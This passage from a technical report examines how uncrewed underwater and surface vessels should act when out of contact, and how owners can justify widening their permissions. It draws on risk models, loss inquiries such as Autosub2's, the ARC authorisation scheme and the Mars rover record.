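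Furgolle says Indonesian fishermen caught an unmarked glider, probably Chinese and military, in their nets in 2021, but The Maritime Executive's *Fisherman Catches Underwater Drone With Chinese Characteristics* dates the discovery, near Selayar Island, to 26 December 2020. The glider, a seven-foot aluminium tube, ended up with the Indonesian Navy's hydrographers in Jakarta. Weeks later, according to Tempo's *Yet Another Chinese Underwater Drone Found in Indonesian Waters* (2021), a fisherman and his son reported a propeller-driven drone with Chinese lettering on a beach in the Anambas Islands.

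RUSI's *Underwater Drone Incidents Point to China’s Expanding Intelligence Gathering* lists four earlier finds of the Chinese Sea Wing glider off Vietnam and Indonesia between November 2016 and January 2020. One had a label naming the institute in Shenyang. We can't calculate a loss rate from these finds without knowing how many gliders were at sea, but they show that a lost glider may well end up with the country whose waters it was measuring.

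If a glider could identify itself, whoever found it would at least know whom to contact. The Lowy Institute's *No flag, no crew, no rights* discusses another drone, found off Lombok, that showed no sign of being able to surface on command, identify itself or respond to the Indonesian authorities. Adding self-identification to the fallback is an easy decision for a civilian owner, but a navy may prefer to lose the vehicle without admitting ownership.

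In November 2023 a Ukrainian Magura V5, an uncrewed attack boat, came ashore in western Crimea. Militarnyi's *MAGURA naval drone discovered off the coast of Crimea* describes it as washed up. Navy Recognition's *Russian blogger claims capture of intact Ukrainian Magura V5 USV* repeated a claim that Russian soldiers had captured it intact, but neither defence ministry had confirmed this at the time. Furgolle accepts that Russian forces recovered it, and estimates that such a boat costs €250,000 to €500,000. Losing the boat's design to an opponent may matter more than losing the money, since the opponent can study how it works and look for ways to stop the next one.

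Furgolle expects navies to pay extra for devices that help them recover a lost drone or make it destroy itself. Self-destruction protects secrets, but it could kill a fisherman who has hauled the drone aboard. An armed drone boat poses a similar danger even without a self-destruct device. The War Zone's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* describes one that turned up far from the war.

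Marica (2026), in *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*, reports that Ukraine lost contact with four uncrewed boats near Sevastopol on the afternoon of 4 June 2026 and suspected Russian electronic warfare. The boats were heading east, but the next day one of them exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța, about 250 km to the west. Those dates allow at most 36 hours for the trip, so the boat averaged at least about 7 km/h. That is much faster than boats normally drift, so its engine was probably still running. The boat might have lost its navigation along with its link, though other faults could have the same result.

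The warning was also slow. Romania's defence minister, cited in European Pravda's *Міноборони Румунії* (2026), said observers had been watching the drone since 06:00, but Ukraine's message about the four boats came only at around 10:00. By then, at least 16 hours had passed since contact failed. An operator who can no longer steer a boat can still warn everyone it might reach, and the lost-contact plan should require this warning as well as the vehicle's own fallback.

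### Should permission shrink or grow?

During a long loss of contact, a vehicle's permissions could either shrink or grow. The cautious rule is to permit less and less until someone answers, because nobody can correct a mistake, the vehicle's orders are going out of date and its position error is growing. The bolder rule is to permit more as the silence continues, because a vehicle waiting for an answer it cannot get wastes more of the mission the longer it waits.

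A simple model can test both. An AUV faces a choice that its order reserved for the operator, and it can act alone or wait T hours for the next contact. Assume that the operator's answer would be right. Let p be the chance that the AUV acts rightly by itself, V the value of success, L the loss from an error and W the cost of waiting. On average, acting alone is worth pV − (1 − p)L and waiting is worth V − W, so acting is better when

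W > (1 − p)(V + L)

Both costs depend on how long the silence lasts. If waiting costs w per hour, then W = wT. An error costs L₀ at the outset and a further h for every hour until someone can correct it, so L = L₀ + hT. The condition becomes

wT > (1 − p)(V + L₀ + hT)

Each extra hour adds w to the left side and (1 − p)h to the right. Longer silence therefore favours autonomy only if w > (1 − p)h. If that holds, acting alone pays once T exceeds

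(1 − p)(V + L₀) / (w − (1 − p)h)

The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units of value, with V + L₀ = 100, w = 1 per hour and h = 10 per hour.

| Chance of acting rightly, p | Expected extra loss per hour, (1 − p)h | Acting alone pays after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.1 hours |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 10 hours |
| 0.92 | 0.8 | 40 hours |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | Never |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | Never |

At p = 0.95 the AUV should follow the bolder rule and act if the next contact is more than 10 hours away. At p = 0.85 it should follow the cautious rule, because acting alone is worse than waiting by 20 units if the silence lasts 10 hours and by 35 if it lasts 40.

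The dividing line depends on the task, so one vehicle may need both rules. A chemical plume disperses while the AUV waits, and following the wrong one in empty water does little harm. With w = 5 and h = 1, acting is better than waiting after just over four hours, even if p is 0.8. An unfamiliar object on the seabed will probably still be there tomorrow. If w is 0.1 and h is 1, a 90 percent chance of handling it correctly is never enough to justify acting.

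In planned silence, T is known. After an unexpected loss, the AUV has to estimate T, and it can use the average because the condition is linear in T. In the earlier example with hourly contacts, the average wait is 1.25 hours if the modem still works. If the modem has broken, we assume the next contact comes at recovery, 100 hours away. Averaged over both cases, the wait is about 6 hours after one miss, so an AUV with p = 0.95 should keep waiting. After a second miss, the average rises to 21 hours, and the AUV should act. With p = 0.85, no number of misses would justify acting.

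Some of the model's omissions change the answer. The model holds p constant, although an AUV that has been out of contact for longer works from older information and a less accurate position estimate. If p starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.1 percentage points for each hour of the interval, acting alone is never the better choice. The 10-hour result is therefore sensitive to small changes in p, and the cautious rule is a better default than it appears from the table.

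Assuming that the operator is always right has the opposite effect. If the operator is right with probability q, and the operator's mistakes do as much harm as the vehicle's, then q − p replaces 1 − p in the condition. With q = 0.93, even the AUV with p = 0.85 should act after 40 hours. An operator who has only a short text message to work from might well be right no more often than that.

The model also measures every loss on the same scale, whoever suffers it. That is reasonable if the owner risks only its own AUV, but not if an error could sink a fishing boat. A weapon needs a separate rule for a lost link. Finally, the model gives the vehicle only two choices, although it can often move to where it can regain contact and request instructions.

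### Restoring reach

Surfacing to ask can be worth the delay. An AUV at 500 metres, climbing and diving at half a metre per second, needs 33 minutes for the round trip and perhaps 10 minutes on the surface. In the model's units, asking carries a penalty of about 0.7 plus the energy used, whereas acting at once with p = 0.95 carries an average penalty of 5. If the surface is safe and somebody answers promptly, the AUV should go up and ask. From 3,000 metres, the round trip alone takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and surfacing may be impossible under ice.

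Regular surfacing limits how long a vehicle is out of contact, but it takes time from the mission. For the AUV at 500 metres, surfacing every six hours takes 12 percent of its time, and surfacing every two hours takes 36 percent. The owner can save time by scheduling contacts just before the decisions most likely to need a person, such as whether to enter a strait, instead of at equal intervals.

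A relay can connect the operator to an AUV without making it surface. In the Plymouth demonstration, Laursen reports, ACUA Ocean's PIONEER boat tracked and controlled an AUV built by ecoSUB Robotics, using an acoustic positioning system made by Sonardyne. A boat like this communicates with the AUV by sound and with the shore by radio. It has to stay within acoustic range, cope with the weather and maintain its own radio link. It doesn't suit an AUV that is meant to stay hidden, because a boat overhead can reveal that the AUV is there.

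Sonardyne and ecoSUB have also put nodes on the seabed, each holding a small AUV in a launch tube. The AUV can lie dormant there until an acoustic signal or a preset trigger wakes it. After launch, the node sends the AUV position updates at ranges of up to 600 metres. In June 2026, an ecoSUB vehicle and another company's AUV navigated at the same time using only the seabed nodes.

This improves navigation, but the range is short. A node with a range of 600 metres covers 1.1 square kilometres, so four nodes cover at most 4.5. Keeping an AUV in range along a 30 km cable would take at least 25 nodes, and covering 100 square kilometres without gaps would take more than 100. A position update also does not let a person communicate with the vehicle. For that, the node needs its own connection to the surface or the shore.

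The US Navy has worked on such connections since the 1990s. *Forward…from the Seaweb* (Strachan, 2026) describes Seaweb, a programme that passed messages between acoustic modems on the seabed and on to surface gateways. In about fifty experiments at sea, it reached submarines and underwater drones in water up to 300 metres deep. It could support operations over areas of 100 to 10,000 square kilometres and worked in Norwegian fjords and under Arctic ice. For deeper water, the Navy considered using Wave Gliders, a type of uncrewed surface craft, as gateways.

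In February 2026 a Navy research centre, NIWC Pacific, asked industry for a successor called NEREUS (Networked Expeditionary Routing and Exchange for Undersea Systems). It would add networking and routing to existing acoustic modems so that drones, sensors and portable nodes could work together over wide areas. Strachan finds it unclear what became of the request, so it shows that the Navy wants such a network but doesn't establish that it has one.

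Seaweb's results are encouraging for places where someone can lay nodes in advance. They matter most under ice, where a vehicle can't surface to contact its operator. But each relay adds delay and another chance of failure. If a message crosses ten links and each passes it 95 percent of the time, only about 60 percent of messages get through at the first attempt. Resending lost messages recovers most of them but takes longer, so such a network is better suited to questions that can wait several minutes than to avoiding a collision.

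### When the control ship is lost

All of these methods rely on someone still being at the other end of the link. On 8 October 2026 the USS Theodore Roosevelt's strike group became the first carrier strike group to deploy with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel. The Navy would not identify the vessel, though it had earlier announced plans to send a Seahawk (Vincent 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). A month later Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the question of what happens to such drones if the ship controlling them is lost.

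The Navy had not settled the peacetime chain of command before the deployment. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, was still working out who should command uncrewed systems across the fleet. Caudle had suggested a single commander for all of them. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, preferred to leave them with the existing communities of surface, submarine and air crews. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the Navy confirm that it has operating concepts for uncrewed vessels before accepting one.

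*Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026), a Navy photograph from April, offers a hint of who might control the vessel. Its caption describes destroyer squadron staff aboard the carrier in an exercise with an uncrewed vessel division. If the squadron also controls the vessel from the carrier in wartime, one attack could remove both the control room and the officers with authority over the vessel.

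Where the vessel sails affects who could take over. Martin expected the Navy to use the deployment to learn whether to station it close in or over the horizon. With antennas at 30 metres on a ship and 10 on the vessel, direct radio reaches about 36 km, so an escort within that range could take control without a satellite. Farther out, the vessel would need a satellite link to another ship or to shore. Returning home may not be a realistic fallback. Caudle, quoted by Shephard, pointed to the problem of crossing 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At 10 knots that takes three weeks, and a vessel that averages one mission-ending fault every 1,000 hours would have a 39 percent chance of breaking down on the way.

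A second ship may have the right radio and software to steer the vessel but not the authority to do so. The order therefore has to name a successor before the vessel departs, and the vessel needs a way to verify the successor's messages. The order should also state which permissions pass to the successor. For example, the successor might be allowed to navigate the vessel and bring it home but not to use force.

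The vessel also needs a way to determine when command passes to the next ship. This is difficult because it can't distinguish a control ship that has stopped transmitting to hide from one that has sunk. If the next ship takes over too soon, the vessel may receive conflicting orders from two captains who each have reason to think they are in command.

A lease on command would avoid most of this. The control ship would renew its authority at fixed intervals, and if a renewal was overdue, the vessel would take orders from the next commander on its list until that commander handed control back. With a two-hour lease, a vessel at 10 knots could travel 37 km before anyone else could redirect it. A shorter lease would reduce that distance, but the control ship would have to transmit more often, and each transmission could help an enemy find it.

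## How much evidence justifies more permission

An owner will eventually want a vehicle to do more than its orders allow, such as stay down longer, go under ice or choose its own route. Someone then has to decide whether its record justifies the change. A vehicle that works out of contact usually has a short record, and nobody observed most of the vehicle's work.

### What an assurance case contains

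An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) report in *ACCESS* that certification in aviation, nuclear power and defence increasingly requires one. As an example, they wrote part of a case for an AUV, covering its Last Response Engine, the safety program that slows the vehicle near obstacles. The AUV comes from a British project whose members include the National Oceanography Centre, a research institute that designs and runs its own AUVs.

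One branch of the case starts from the claim that whenever the program senses a fixed obstacle nearby, it switches to high caution and commands the autopilot to slow to 0.1 metres per second. The claim assumes the operator is not in control and depends on separate arguments that the sensors and the autopilot work. The branch then divides into smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
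| The program switches to high caution when there is a risk of collision | The design contains the necessary switching rules |
| It tells the autopilot to slow to 0.1 m/s | The design gives that command on entering the mode |
| It never deadlocks | A computer-checked proof |
| It accepts no navigation input from the operator | None yet |
| The finished software behaves like the design | None yet |

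The first three rows concern a design on paper and would hold even if the finished software contained a programming mistake, so the empty last row is the most important. An unfinished case is still useful because a regulator or owner can see what evidence to ask for.

Wei and colleagues automated the evidence checks with software called ACME, which links each claim to the file that supports it and can recheck them all on request. It searches the design for the switching rules and sends the deadlock proof to the proof checker Isabelle. When the team deliberately put an error into that proof, ACME marked the evidence as broken.

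ACME also calculates what share of the faults in safety-related parts are either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. The team set the minimum at 90 percent, and the parts they list from the proximity sensor's power supply reach 93 percent. If an engineer replaced the microcontroller with one without error-correcting memory, the share would drop to 17 percent and ACME would flag the problem. People still have to write the argument and decide which evidence is good enough.

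The software can also check part of the case during a mission. Every 50 milliseconds, it checks that the obstacle readings are plausible, for example that no obstacle appears more than 50 metres away to the north or south. If the check fails, the part of the argument that depends on the sensor no longer holds, and the vehicle can move to a safe state. The team tried this only in simulation because the AUV was not ready for operational trials. A range check would catch a broken sensor that reported a wall 900 metres away, but not one that reported 30 metres when the wall was 3 metres away.

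To measure the time saved, three engineers each prepared cases for two subsystems, one from the AUV and one from a rescue robot. The AUV's power supply took 505 minutes by hand, 262 with general modelling tools and 87 with ACME. The rescue robot's navigation unit took 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes. Only one engineer used each method, so some of the difference may be due to the engineers, and the test did not measure whether the faster cases were better. But speed also has a safety benefit, because an owner is more likely to recheck a case after every software update if it takes an hour or two instead of several days.

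### Setting an acceptable chance of loss

An assurance case can't determine how safe is safe enough. The National Oceanography Centre developed a way to quantify this after its Autosub2 vehicle was lost on 16 February 2005 under 250 metres of ice, about 15 km inside the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica.

The board of inquiry could not examine the wreck, so it estimated how likely each explanation was. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, reports that a loss of power and an abort command were equally likely. An abort normally sends an AUV to the surface, which it cannot reach under an ice shelf. The board put the chance that the fault came from manufacture or assembly at 52 percent, from maintenance at 25 percent and from design at 14 percent. It accepted that the engineers had followed sound practice, but called their lack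 of a formal procedure for assessing risk "a major management weakness".

Under the procedure that followed, the vehicle's responsible owner first sets an acceptable probability of losing it. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, derive this figure from the cost of buying and running the vehicle, how much it has been used, and how much risk the owner will accept. The lead scientist then lists the missions, and engineers calculate the chance of loss. If that chance exceeds the acceptable level, they have to reduce the risk or drop some missions.

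The calculation is difficult because a loss rate can't be measured from a single vehicle before that vehicle is lost. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, used faults to estimate the risk instead. Autosub3, the replacement vehicle, had 67 faults in about 2,200 km of travel, all in open water. For each fault, experts estimated the chance that it would have caused the vehicle's loss in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Outside experts judged 63 of the faults, and the centre's own engineers judged the rest.

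The researchers combined these estimates into a survival curve. If fault i happened at distance rᵢ and had a probability Pᵢ of causing a loss, the chance of surviving to distance r is

S(r) = product of (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ) over all faults with rᵢ < r

In the standard form of this method, nᵢ is the number of missions that reached at least rᵢ. Suppose 40 missions reached at least 20 km, one of them developed a fault at that distance, and the experts gave that fault a 60 percent chance of causing a loss. The fault would multiply the chance of surviving beyond 20 km by 1 − 0.6/40, or 0.985.

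The experts disagreed widely. One expert's estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf averaged 7 percent across the faults, while another's averaged 39 percent. Brito and Griffiths therefore built an optimistic and a pessimistic model. For ice shelves, the optimistic model used two experts' estimates and the pessimistic model used six.

They applied the models to a campaign planned for January 2009 under the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The centre's director set a limit for each of four possible programmes, and the initial estimates exceeded all four limits.

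| Programme | Acceptable chance of loss | Calculated chance, optimistic to pessimistic | Distance to monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The main remedy, shown in the last column, was to monitor the AUV over the first stretch of a mission before committing it to the ice, because many faults appear early. On the optimistic curve, the chance of survival falls by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km, to 0.90, and by only 2 in the next 70, to 0.88. An AUV that has survived the first 30 km therefore has a 0.88/0.90, or 98 percent, chance of surviving the next 70.

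The team also redesigned an actuator that had failed and removed the related faults from the data. That is reasonable if the repair works, but if engineers delete every fault they believe they have fixed, the data will overstate the vehicle's reliability. The calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten 5 km missions without a fault.

Autosub3 made three successful trips under the glacier. On the fourth, it hit the ice 55 km in, damaged its nose and still reached the meeting point. The centre's engineers judged that such a fault had a 58 percent chance of causing a loss. But Autosub3 had detected a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions to map it. With the collision added to the model, the estimated risk of loss was about 5 percent for each mission and 9 percent for the two combined. The director approved both missions, and they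 succeeded.

Those estimates may have been too low. The updated survival curve was

S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716)

with r in kilometres. Each mission was to cover about 100 km under the ice, with a monitoring distance of 48 km. If the monitored stretch comes first, the chance of surviving the rest is S(148)/S(48), which gives a risk of 8 percent per mission and about 15 percent for both. The published figures match S(100)/S(48), which counts only 52 km after monitoring. Even 15 percent is below the 20 percent that the director had accepted for the full programme, so the decision might have been the same.

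The campaign's success is weak evidence that the model was right, because a vehicle with a 50 percent chance of loss would also have returned half the time. The procedure's more certain benefit was that a named person accepted a stated risk before launch and had to reconsider it after the collision.

*Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) presented the method to a wider audience of risk specialists. Loh, Brito and Bose (2019) later combined expert knowledge with a risk matrix, a grid that ranks hazards by likelihood and severity, and worked through an example based on an upcoming under-ice mission. Chen (2023) reviewed the field systematically in a doctoral thesis. Expert judgement remains central because few teams have lost enough vehicles to estimate risk from loss records alone.

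### Earning permission in steps

Each approval under the Autosub procedure covers one campaign. Graduated authorisation goes further, widening permission in steps as a record of good performance builds up. The most detailed recent scheme is ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), which Eide and Holt published in September 2026. ARC comes from Wybe Labs, a company that also wrote two of the three assessment schemes ARC combines and would presumably benefit if others adopted them. ARC's authorisation rules are mainly for robots in institutions, and the worked example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home.

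ARC has three layers. The AI model first goes through the ASIMOV safety tests, and an independent body then assesses the whole robot on eight scores. In the worked example, the robot's weighted average is 857, but its score for generalisation (coping with situations it was not trained for) is 720, below the assessors' minimum of 750, so it gets only conditional approval. This is a sensible use of separate scores, particularly for a vehicle that will face unfamiliar situations at sea.

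The third layer, authorisation, applies to one robot doing one type of task at one site, so the same robot can have more freedom in a warehouse than in a care home. Evidence from a controlled setting does not count towards permission in a less controlled one. Under a similar rule, an AUV's owner could not use its good record in open water to justify a mission under ice.

The care home robot starts with a provisional grant and works under supervision. To earn more autonomy, it has to meet four conditions:

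- at least 400 supervised hours on the task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- correct use of its fallback procedure at least 98 percent of the time
- no unresolved incident as serious as a minor injury or a near miss

If the robot's performance no longer meets the conditions, the scheme automatically suspends the grant and lowers the robot's autonomy by one level. A minor injury or a near miss also triggers automatic suspension, and a serious injury ends the grant.

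Robots that keep learning are allowed less autonomy. On a scale from A0 (remote control) to A5 (unrestricted autonomy), a robot can reach A4 if its software is fixed or changes only through approved updates. A robot that learns on site can reach A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet can reach only A2 unless someone approves its updates for each site. These limits address a real problem, because an AUV that adapted during a 16-day mission could leave port with tested software and return with software nobody had assessed. Its owner can avoid this by freezing the software at sea and updating it ashore.

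Other parts of ARC need changes to work when a vehicle is out of contact. The fallback procedure ends with the robot notifying the person responsible and waiting for help, which a submerged AUV may be unable to do. The intervention rate is a bigger problem because it is zero whenever nobody can intervene, so an AUV could behave badly and still keep its grant. The owner would instead have to count something the vehicle can record, such as runtime monitor activations or missed waypoints, and the vehicle would have to apply any suspension itself.

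### What 400 hours can show

The ARC threshold of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. Eide and Holt describe the figures as informed proposals that still need testing against real deployments.

Suppose interventions come at random, at a true rate of λ per hour. The chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). After a clean record, the upper limit on λ with 95 percent confidence is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

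e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 400 clean hours, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, which is three times the ARC threshold. To show that the true rate is no more than 0.25 per 100 hours, the robot would need 3/0.0025, or 1,200, clean hours. With one intervention, the factor of 3 becomes about 4.74. The limit after 400 hours then rises to about 1.2 per 100 hours, and the robot would need about 1,900 hours to show a rate of no more than 0.25 per 100 hours.

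The same arithmetic gives the chance that a robot will pass, meaning that it needs no more than one intervention in 400 hours.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Expected in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 74% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20% |
| 1.00 | 4 | 9% |

A robot that needs help three times as often as the threshold allows has a one-in-five chance of passing. If it were allowed three separate 400-hour trials, its chance of passing at least one would be almost one in two. A robot exactly at the threshold fails about a quarter of the time.

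This may be acceptable in a care home, where staff are nearby, an intervention may only mean moving a stuck robot, and supervisors keep collecting data after the robot receives permission. Eide and Holt also require more hours for higher levels of autonomy, much as aviation regulators ask for more evidence for riskier drone flights.

The threshold is far too weak for a vehicle that nobody can help. Even if an AUV truly needed only 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, it would have a 63 percent chance of needing at least one during a 400-hour voyage. The owner in the earlier example, who could accept a 2.5 percent chance of losing a $2 million AUV, would need 120 missions in a row without a loss (3/0.025) to demonstrate that rate.

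The University of Gothenburg lost its AUV Ran even though the team had built up missions in stages. They began outside the ice and near the seabed, and only later sent Ran close to the underside of the ice, according to the university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. A team member quoted by the National Oceanography Centre (2024) said that "over 40 missions below ice gave us confidence". In January 2024, on the last planned dive of an Antarctic expedition, Ran failed to appear at its meeting point. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones did not find it.

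Forty missions without a loss are consistent with a true risk of up to about 7 percent per mission. At that rate, a vehicle has a roughly even chance of being lost in its next ten missions. The team may have been right to go ahead, since the data were valuable and no one was on board. But the risk could still have been substantial, and the last missions in a staged programme are usually harder than most of the earlier ones.

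### Finding evidence where nobody can watch

Supervised hours are hardest to accumulate where a vehicle most needs to operate without supervision. Autosub3 covered 510 km under the Pine Island Glacier, which takes about 83 hours at its usual speed of 1.7 metres per second. The whole campaign therefore amounted to about a fifth of ARC's 400 hours, and nobody could supervise the vehicle in ARC's sense during that time. Reaching 1,200 hours would take more than 14 such campaigns without a serious fault, so an owner has to use substitutes for supervised hours.

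Simulation is the cheapest source of evidence. *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that plans made with simplified models can fail in practice. Its method generates several plans for an AUV, runs each in a more detailed simulation and chooses the most reliable. This is a good way to compare plans, because errors in the simulator may affect all of them similarly.

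Simulation is much less reliable for estimating the chance of loss. In Autosub3's log, mechanical problems were the largest group, with 20 of the 67 faults. In one case, a line came loose and jammed the motor. In another, a rudder actuator overheated, partly because someone had covered its wiring with tape, and the AUV spent most of the mission going round in circles. A simulator would reproduce those faults only if its designer had thought of them, so a thousand simulated hours can provide almost no evidence about wiring even when they are strong evidence about route planning.

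Recorded logs contain real noise, seabeds and faults. An engineer can run new object-recognition software on old sonar data and count its mistakes, if someone has established what the objects were. Logs are less useful for testing decisions. If the new software would have turned left where the old vehicle went right, the log doesn't contain what the sonar would have detected on the left.

Fault logs can also make a short record more informative. The rule of three counts only failures, so a mission that nearly failed counts the same as an uneventful one. Brito and Griffiths weighted each near miss by how easily it could have caused a loss. However, the result depends on whose weights they use, as the large gap between the optimistic and pessimistic models shows.

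An owner can also install new software without giving it authority. The existing controller keeps steering while the new software records what it would have done, and engineers compare the two after recovery. Unlike supervision, this works when the vehicle is out of contact, so an AUV can gather evidence under ice while following a plan its owner already trusts. Ten AUVs, each making one 10-hour dive a week, could collect 1,200 hours in 12 weeks. ARC would not count those hours towards a grant for any one robot, because each grant requires supervised hours on the task at that site. This rule is too strict for evidence about identical software, but sensible for faults that differ between vehicles, such as a badly assembled connector.

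Like replaying logs, this approach doesn't show what would have happened after the new software's first different decision. It is most useful for choices with a clear answer that people can check later. For instance, the new software might propose a detour to photograph a cable that may be damaged, and a ship could later check the cable.

Trials within range let the software act while people can still step in. At the RAMI 2025 competition in La Spezia, Italy, AUVs had to inspect a simulated undersea accident, find a damaged pipe and close a valve. *Advancing Accessible Underwater Robotics* (2026) describes a course of 50 by 25 metres, with water 4 to 6 metres deep and visibility of 1 to 3 metres. Success there is useful evidence that an AUV can recognise and handle objects in murky water. The course provides little evidence about long-distance navigation, because an AUV with the 0.5 percent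 position error of the earlier corridor example would be off by only 25 centimetres after travelling its 50-metre length.

Short trials are good for testing fallbacks because the team can cause a loss of contact at will. Showing that a fallback works at least 98 percent of the time takes about 150 consecutive successes, by the rule of three. A team could switch off the modem 150 times in a few weeks, while waiting for 150 accidental losses of contact could take years. The team should vary the currents, depths and battery levels, since 150 repeats of one easy case would prove little.

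How well trial results carry over to the open sea depends on what causes the failures. A loose connector or a software crash can show up near the ship as easily as far away. The Autosub2 inquiry put the likelihood that the cause lay in manufacture, assembly or maintenance at 77 percent, which is a strong reason to monitor the start of every mission. But monitoring Autosub3 for 48 km in open water could not have tested how it would avoid an ice ceiling, which is what went wrong on its fourth trip under the glacier.

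Loss records also differ greatly between vehicles. Griffiths and Trembanis believed in 2007 that none of the roughly 150 AUVs made by Hydroid had been lost, although one had been missing for ten months before someone found it. Eight of the first ten Seagliders disappeared during early development and operations, and two of the next twelve had been lost by September 2005. An owner can't safely rely on the record of another design, or even of an early version of the same design, without asking how the vehicles differ.

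### The comparison with Mars rovers

NASA's Mars rovers provide a longer record of operators permitting more autonomy when signals are delayed. Mars is on average 225 million km away, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way and nobody can steer a rover live. For 28 years, people on Earth have instead planned routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and left the rover to follow them.

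The Perseverance rover now makes many of the smaller decisions itself. Its navigation software assesses terrain up to 15 metres ahead, compares possible paths and steers around obstacles, including closely spaced ones that earlier rovers could not handle. People still mark areas it must stay within or avoid. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) reports that more than 90 percent of the rover's journey had relied on autonomous driving, and that its longest drive, in June 2025, was 411.7 metres.

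By 14 June 2026 Perseverance had driven 42.195 km, the length of a marathon, in five years and four months. The older rover Opportunity took 11 years and two months to cover that distance, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). Better autonomy probably explains part of the difference, but the rovers also differ in hardware, power supply and scientific tasks. The 90 percent figure measures how much NASA uses autonomous driving, so it is good evidence that NASA permits it widely, but it doesn't show how often it fails.

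In a December 2025 test, NASA had Anthropic's Claude models use orbital images to choose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars, of 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. Two successes alone are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78 percent, so the main justification for the drives was these checks and the rover's existing ability to avoid obstacles. An AUV's owner could likewise test an AI-written plan on a virtual copy of the vehicle before departure.

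The rest of the Mars record transfers less well to AUVs. A rover that meets something unexpected can usually stop and wait in place for instructions. It has no traffic to avoid, and its team can study each drive before approving the next. An AUV in a current may drift if it stops, and its owner may not see any data until the mission ends. The closest match is an AUV that works in short stages over a quiet seabed, where it can settle safely and report before continuing.

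## Trust and responsibility when nobody can watch

Even with good evidence about a vehicle, an owner can trust it too much or too little. If the vehicle will be out of contact for days, the owner can act on that trust only once, when deciding whether to let it leave. Someone also has to be responsible for what it does after it leaves.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a vehicle as much as its reliability warrants. A pilot might leave a glider to hold its course unattended, because the logs show that it can, but keep it away from harbours, where it has no track record. Like capability, trust is calibrated separately for each function, and calibrating it can mean trusting a vehicle less.

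A crew that has repaired the same AUV for ten years may be fond of it and recognise every noise it makes, but none of that is evidence of how it will behave under ice. Trust involves more than familiarity, according to *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game* (de Rosa and Strode, 2022), a study from a NATO research centre. People may ignore good information from a system they trust too little, or misuse one they trust too much.

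An owner can check whether operators' trust is calibrated by asking them before each dive how likely the vehicle is to perform a function correctly, then comparing their answers with the logs. If an operator says 95 percent before each of 100 dives and the vehicle succeeds on 80, the operator trusts it too much.

Researchers more often measure neglect tolerance, which is how long users will look away from a robot before checking on it again. *Why did the Robot do That?* reports that people leave a robot unchecked for longer when they can better predict what it will do next, and that adding information to a control interface for USVs improved users' trust. Neglect tolerance measures how much people rely on a robot, but not whether they are right to. It also depends on users being able to check whenever they like. If a glider surfaces every six hours, a pilot who wants to check it every hour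 can only shorten the dives or keep it ashore.

### How trust goes wrong out of sight

Operators can trust a distant vehicle too much because they see few of its mistakes. Suppose an AUV makes a dangerous mistake on one mission in ten, such as passing too close to a wreck, and one such mistake in ten causes damage. The AUV has a 60 percent chance of completing 50 missions undamaged, and if it does, it will on average have made four or five dangerous mistakes that nobody noticed. If engineers read the logs after each mission and found half the mistakes, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 50 missions would fall to 8 percent.

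Bad luck can also lead an owner to trust a vehicle too little. A vehicle that fails on 2 percent of missions has a 6 percent chance of failing at least once in its first three. Among 20 owners of identical vehicles, about one would see such an early failure and might conclude that the design fails a third of the time. An accident tends to correct an owner who trusts a vehicle too much, but an owner who trusts it too little may stop using it and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

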